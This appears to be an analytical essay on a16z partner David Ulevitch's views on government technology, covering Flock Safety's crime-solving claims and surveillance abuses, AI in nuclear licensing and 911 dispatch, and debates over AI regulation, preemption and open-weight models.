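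The Pentagon's strongest argument comes from Amodei's own comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. The analyst Ben Thompson, whose essay on the dispute was the subject of an episode of The a16z Show, argues that a state couldn't let a private company control anything that powerful. If AI does become that powerful, the government will need to set the limits in law. The courts are also part of the democratic system Ulevitch says he trusts, and one found that the government had probably broken the law when it punished Anthropic.

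### Does Flock solve crime?

Ulevitch makes the same argument about the police, who he thinks deserve good tools under the control of local voters. His main example is Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras record the license plate, make, model and color of each passing car for police to search. According to *We Can (and Do) Solve Crime* (Ulevitch and Immerman, 2026), the founders built a prototype for under $1,000 from an Android phone, a solar panel and a bigger battery. Older systems needed costly hardware and trenches for power cables, so most towns went without. Flock's software can also find a car with no plate by features such as a roof rack or a dent.

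Ulevitch and George (2021) wrote in *Investing in Flock Safety* that American police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 17 percent of property crimes. Ulevitch argues that better evidence would help police solve more. He also argues that it would make policing more objective, because officers could look for a particular car instead of relying on hunches about drivers. That is plausible, though someone still decides where to put the cameras and which cars to search for.

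Flock's own totals are hard to reconcile:

| Source | Claim | Crimes per year | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulevitch, Langley and McMahill (2024), in *Drones, Data, and Deterrence* | Solves about 2,200 crimes a day | About 800,000 | Over 4,000 |
| The a16z Show's *What It Takes to Clear a Million Crimes a Year* (2026) | Helps solve over a million crimes a year | Over 1,000,000 | Over 6,000 |
| Ulevitch and Immerman, a month later | Helps solve 700,000 crimes a year | 700,000 | Not given |

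If the lowest figure is right, Flock was helping with fewer crimes in 2026 than it claimed to solve in 2024, even though it was operating in about 50% more cities.

All three totals are also very large compared with the number of crimes police solve. American police record roughly 1.2 million violent crimes and 6 million property crimes a year. At the rates Ulevitch and George cited, they would solve about 1.6 million of these. Flock's lowest total would mean it helped solve more than 40 percent of those, and its highest would mean more than 60 percent. Flock may be counting drug cases and other offenses outside these categories, or cases that police would have solved anyway. The 2024 post also equated its figure with 10 percent of reported crime. That estimate came from a Flock study, and 404 Media reported that an academic who had overseen the research later had concerns about its data.

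Ulevitch and Immerman point out that Tulsa solved every homicide in 2024 and that crime in Las Vegas often fell by 20 percent or more in a year. But murder fell sharply across the country in 2024 and 2025, so judging Flock's effect requires a comparison with similar cities that didn't use it. a16z also cites a study in which police cameras in Montevideo, Uruguay, cut crime by 20 percent, but those cameras filmed streets and didn't read license plates.

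Independent studies of plate readers have found more modest benefits. Criminologists at George Mason University ran a randomized trial in two Virginia jurisdictions, using older readers mounted on patrol cars, and found no measurable effect on crime. Their later work found some evidence that plate readers help police solve car thefts and robberies. Flock very probably helps with some investigations, but its totals don't show how many would have failed without it.

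### Who agreed to the cameras?

Ulevitch told Hoffman that some jurisdictions would accept license-plate readers because they didn't want crime. That is reasonable if each community makes its own choice and lives with the results. But a16z's investment case for Flock depends on police agencies pooling their evidence, which makes the cameras more valuable as more towns join. Drivers who pass through a town where they can't vote can also end up in the database.

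Many of the early decisions to buy this technology were not made by elected councils. *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities* recounts that Flock first sold to homeowners' associations, whose boards could approve a camera for $2,000 to $3,000 a year without a long procurement process. In Las Vegas, Horowitz and his wife donated about $6.3 million toward police equipment from Flock and the drone maker Skydio, according to a16z's *Safety First*. The donation gave the police technology that the city might not have funded and gave two a16z companies a prominent customer. Ulevitch and Immerman now cite the city's results as evidence for Flock.

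Some communities have changed their minds. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with Flock in 2025. The company took down cameras there and then put them back, and the city sent a cease-and-desist letter to get them removed.

Ulevitch and Immerman write that Flock's protections ensure it "cannot be used for surveillance or to violate privacy", but police have already used it in these ways. A Kansas police chief used Flock more than 200 times to track his former girlfriend and her new partner. A Texas sheriff's office searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion, though the sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Local officers also ran searches for federal immigration agents. Flock later acknowledged pilot programs with federal agencies, including Customs and Border Protection. It paused them after Illinois officials found that the border agency had accessed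 the state's data in breach of state law.

Flock replies that its customers own the data and decide who can see it, that it deletes images after 30 days by default, and that it records every search. Those records helped expose several of the abuses. Flock has also added filters to block searches related to immigration or abortion in states that forbid such searches. These filters are usage restrictions, and police accept them from a company whose board includes Ulevitch. Flock can say that it is enforcing laws passed by elected legislators, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that went beyond the law. Even so, the example shows that a supplier can restrict its customers without taking over their decisions.

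Flock had also planned a partnership with Amazon's Ring that would have let police ask doorbell-camera owners for video. The companies cancelled it in February 2026, days after a Super Bowl advertisement showed Ring cameras searching a neighborhood for a lost dog. Many viewers imagined the same network being used to search for people. The companies said the integration would have taken more time and resources than expected. It never launched, so Ring sent no customer videos to Flock.

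### Nuclear licenses, 911 calls and air traffic control

Ulevitch also sees opportunities for AI in civilian government. His most specific example concerns nuclear reactors. When a designer changes part of a reactor, someone has to search hundreds of thousands of pages of rules for every regulation the change affects. In a May 2025 interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *David Ulevitch on American Dynamism* (2025), he said this could take three months and cost $10 million in consultants' fees, but a language model could do it in minutes. Regulators could use the same tool to review the application.

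This would save time, but finding the relevant rules is only part of getting a license. The applicant still has to show that the reactor is safe, which may require experiments, and the regulator has to check the work. Construction can also take longer than licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, about four years after receiving the application, and the builders then took more than a decade to finish them. Ulevitch's other idea, to build more copies of Vogtle with the same workers and suppliers, addresses the construction delay.

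The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California uses AI to search technical records, and Idaho National Laboratory began working with Microsoft in 2025 on AI software that drafts nuclear licensing documents. Neither use replaces the safety review.

Ulevitch wants AI to sort incoming 911 calls so that human dispatchers get better information sooner. a16z backed Prepared, whose software lets callers send video, photos and text, and can translate and transcribe what they say. Las Vegas police received it through a $400,000 donation from the Horowitzes, and a16z says the 911 center now answers calls in 30 seconds. The software may not be the only reason for that speed, because the couple also paid for a gym, an ice machine and a cappuccino machine there, and fewer staff have been quitting.

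BTW Media's *David Ulevitch and the public safety capital test* points out that investment in Prepared doesn't show that the company improves emergency response, and that a mistake in an AI translation or summary could change the meaning of a call. Many emergency call centers also need new networks before they can fully use these tools. BTW Media cites an April 2026 federal estimate that finishing this upgrade nationwide would cost $5.8 billion to $9.3 billion, and Ulevitch hasn't said who should pay for it.

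His air traffic control proposal has even less substance. After controllers at Newark lost radar and radio contact in spring 2025, he suggested that a startup could replace the country's 30-year-old radar. A failed data line caused that outage, so new radar alone wouldn't have prevented it. The Federal Aviation Administration has since hired Peraton, an established contractor, to manage a much wider overhaul.

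Ulevitch told Arena that American regulators had become "no" people who hide behind paperwork, when they should be partners who help companies get licenses and obey the law. He said regulators in many other countries already work this way, but didn't name one. Early advice and firm deadlines could help a company without lowering safety standards. But the United States has tried a closer partnership in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until the mid-1970s. Congress split up the agency, partly because critics thought promoting the industry had made it too lenient. Ulevitch hasn't explained how regulators who act as partners would avoid the same problem.

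### Barbaccia and Glover

a16z has recruited two advisers with recent experience of government technology. Greg Barbaccia was the federal chief information officer, who oversees technology policy across civilian agencies. Jeffrey Glover joined Ulevitch and a Flock executive in Glover, Sidhu and Ulevitch (2026), in *The Plan to Make American Crime Obsolete*, where he described the technology that the Arizona Department of Public Safety was building around its officers.

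Both men know how agencies choose and use new products, which could help a16z's companies build better ones and win contracts. Barbaccia has a second tie to the industry through the software contractor Palantir. Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026) report in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* that he left government in July 2026 to return there. They also report that thousands of technologists had left the federal workforce in the turbulent period before his departure. Agencies that lose such people have fewer experts of their own to judge what companies are selling them.

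## AI regulation, the safety movement and open models

Ulevitch wants regulators to act as partners, but he has said very little about how the law should treat AI. He appears to have taken no public position on SB 1047 (California's 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models), state AI laws, federal preemption, chip exports, open weights, or the people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. His firm, a16z, has argued about most of these at length. As a senior partner, he may well agree, but other people there made those arguments.

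### What Ulevitch has said

The closest thing to a policy statement with Ulevitch's name on it is a16z's Machine Age Fund announcement. In it, he and his partners call a faster physical buildout of AI "our social and national imperative" but don't mention regulation.

Ulevitch also interviewed Horowitz at the firm's Washington summit. Horowitz complained on The a16z Show that Americans dwell on AI's dangers, and said people could manage them as they had managed fire. Ulevitch called himself an optimist but gave no view on particular rules. (People manage fire partly through building codes, which apply before anything burns.)

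Ulevitch's own remarks are more general. He told Arena Magazine that AI reminds him of the early internet, because someone without technical training now needs only an idea and the drive to build it. He admires DNS for working by voluntary agreement, but he hasn't said that AI should work the same way. Network operators follow the shared rules of DNS because they all lose if domain names stop working. Voluntary agreement would be less reliable for AI, because a company that releases a dangerous model might bear little of the harm.

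When Ulevitch denied having a "God complex", he said he trusted elected leaders to make the laws. State legislators are elected too, so trusting elected leaders is no particular reason to want fewer AI laws.

### Does AI help cyber defenders more?

Ulevitch's clearest claim about AI is that it helps defenders in computer security, the field where he made his name. He told Arena that attackers have long had the advantage because they can try as often as they like and need to succeed only once. Most organizations fall below what he calls the "cybersecurity poverty line" and can't afford the best people or tools. AI agents can monitor a network continuously and look for its weaknesses, which he thinks gives defenders "a better fighting chance". He acknowledged that AI makes attackers more capable too.

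Events in 2026 support part of this. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, withheld their methods and said the public faced no immediate threat.

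Defenders were first both times, as Ulevitch would hope, but in December they had unreleased models that attackers couldn't use. A head start also helps only if people replace the weak systems in time, and small organizations below Ulevitch's poverty line will probably be among the last to do so.

### The Little Tech Agenda

a16z's political program took shape in July 2024, when Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They argued that large companies lobby for rules that new competitors can't afford to follow, a practice known as regulatory capture. They promised to support politicians who help startups and oppose those who don't, regardless of party.

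Compliance can cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. If a law cost every developer $2 million a year, a startup with $5 million in revenue would spend 40 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.02 percent.

Legislators can avoid this by exempting small companies. The final version of SB 1047 applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. California's narrower 2025 law, SB 53, places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In a post archived by The Code, Amodei says Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accuses him of wanting a "DMV for AI". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) counters that plenty of industries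 thrive despite safety regulation.

Exempting startups wouldn't fully address a16z's concern, because many startups build on models that larger companies publish. If a law made those companies responsible for whatever other people did with their models, they might stop publishing them. Even exempt startups would then lose access to those models.

The firm's campaign against SB 1047 was less careful. a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, an interview with one of its partners, warned that developers could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to a new state agency. Legislators removed the agency and the perjury provision before passing the bill, which the governor vetoed. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely calls the campaign misleading but accepts that there was a reasonable case against the bill. He also recalls that a16z told President Biden in 2023 that researchers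 had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Martin Casado, an a16z partner, later retracted the claim.

### Punishing use or regulating development

*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) sets out the firm's current position, which is that the law should punish people who use AI to cause harm rather than regulate model development. One organization may train an open model, another may run it on its servers, and a third may build a product with it. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that the company selling the product is usually responsible for any harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it. Ben Brooks, then at Stability AI, compared this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

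Punishing misuse works well for fraud or harassment, where police can often find the culprit and a court can compensate the victim, but much less well for a disaster no court could remedy. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, so another law against misuse would do little to stop someone willing to make one.

Horowitz gave the firm's answer in a 2024 conversation quoted by Masnick (2026) in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. He said governments should regulate AI when problems appear, and compared acting earlier to outlawing cars because someone might build an uncontrollable one that drives 500 miles an hour. But governments can set conditions on a technology in advance without banning it, as the United States does by requiring carmakers to certify that new cars meet federal safety standards before selling them.

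Andreessen went further in 2023, calling the belief that AI threatens human existence "non-scientific", according to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023). It is fair to ask what evidence would disprove that belief. Researchers can't test for extinction, but they can test whether a model helps people make pathogens or break into networks, and whether it deceives its operators. Those results would be useful to a legislator who doubted that AI threatens human existence.

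### State laws and federal preemption

a16z argued in 2025 that Congress should govern model development while states police harmful conduct within their borders. Supporters of this kind of preemption worry about a patchwork of conflicting rules. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) cites a count of about 100 AI measures in 38 states. The count exaggerates the burden on developers, since many of these measures have nothing to do with training models. North Dakota, for example, prohibited people from using AI-powered robots to stalk others, which is just the sort of law a16z recommends.

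Ramaswamy and Perault cite early versions of New York's RAISE Act, which covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Anyone can run an open model in New York, so a developer elsewhere might have had to comply without choosing to do business there. Legislators could fix this by limiting which developers the law covers.

Preemption can also leave companies with no rules. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, later cut to five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. LawAI says the moratorium would have eliminated nearly all targeted state regulation of AI and "replaced it with nothing". That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws itself, so the task force has to win its cases.

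A later proposal, the Great American AI Act, would preempt state laws for three years. Gabriel Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that even three years is too long, because states trying different rules at the same time will find ideas that a single regulator would miss. He wants Congress to set minimum standards for national security and existential safety and let states go further. That would protect experimentation, but a company operating nationally would still have to follow many sets of rules.

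### Did regulation give China its lead?

a16z also argues that restricting AI would help China win. Its evidence is mostly about open models, which Midha called "China's game right now" at the Fortune Global Forum, as Nolan reported in *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* (2025). Ramaswamy and Perault write that 80 percent of developers building with open tools use Chinese ones. They add that Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30 percent of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. The second figure comes from a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many different models, so it probably misses most use of ChatGPT and other consumer apps.

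China appeared to lead in open models. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

It is much less clear that regulation caused this. Ramaswamy and Perault think early talk of restrictions discouraged American developers from publishing models, but they also say the restrictive proposals failed. American companies had a commercial reason to keep their best models closed, because they sold access to them. China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, and its developers still took the lead in open models.

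Limits on foreign access may be a bigger risk to American influence. In June 2026, Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argues that such limits give other countries a reason to invest in open alternatives. In a16z's 2025 discussion, Ulevitch said he wants allies to have American technologies. He was talking mainly about defense, but allies that can't count on access to American models have good reason to choose others.

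### The July 2026 open-weights letter

On July 24, 2026, a group of companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists a16z among the signers. Only organizations signed, so Ulevitch's name does not appear.

The signers argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model themselves or depending on one supplier. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models would have saved consumers $25 billion in 2025. The competition argument is the most convincing part of the firm's case, and Amodei accepts much of it.

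Ramaswamy and Perault's argument that a country supplying the models will also spread its own values is weaker, because users can retrain an open model. The American company Perplexity did so with China's DeepSeek R1 to remove censorship. A supplier would mainly influence the people who use its model unchanged.

The signers admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find more flaws in a model they can examine. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban. He doubts that openness necessarily favors defenders, because an attacker might use AI to weaponize a virus quickly while a defense took years. He wants mandatory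 safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

a16z prefers to ask about marginal risk, the danger that openness adds compared with a closed model. Ramaswamy and Perault point out that a federal review in 2024 recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. The comparison is sensible, but the answer can change as models improve. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their cryptographic methods secret. If a developer had already published a model able to find the same weaknesses, nobody could have withdrawn it from attackers. Testing before release would give developers a chance to discover such abilities while they could still act.

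### Leading the Future and the firm's interests

a16z has put a great deal of money behind its views. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, reported in December 2024 that Casado no longer wanted to lead the debate. The following year the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend on elections. The committee chose as its first target Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

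In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026) argues that the weak rules a16z favors would protect its investments. He examines 18 of those investments, including Doublespeed, which runs thousands of fake social media accounts to make AI-generated advertising look like posts by real people. a16z did not respond to his request for comment. The firm has also backed Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish open models and signed the July letter. Brooks, whose paper-company comparison Ramaswamy and Perault quote, now works for Black Forest Labs.

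Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since free open models compete with the access it sells. But Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they sell closed models, so a company's business model doesn't reliably predict its position.

Andreessen and Horowitz say they enter politics only to defend startups. Masnick doubts this, partly because Andreessen has long sat on Meta's board. Masnick also points out that they criticized Biden's approach to powerful models but stayed silent in June 2026, when the Trump administration forced Anthropic to turn off two models and made OpenAI limit a release. a16z did sign the open-weights letter a month later, while the administration was considering action against open models, so it has been willing to oppose the administration on at least one AI question.

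### The White House accord

By December 2026 the federal government was relying heavily on voluntary commitments. Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31, 2027.

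These commitments avoid a16z's main objection because they apply to six very large companies, not startups. They fit less well with the firm's view that government should focus on harmful uses, since they concern how developers manage their own work. They also leave state laws in place. Ulevitch's recent work for a16z has dealt with crime, AI hardware and new advisers, and he does not appear to have commented on the accord.
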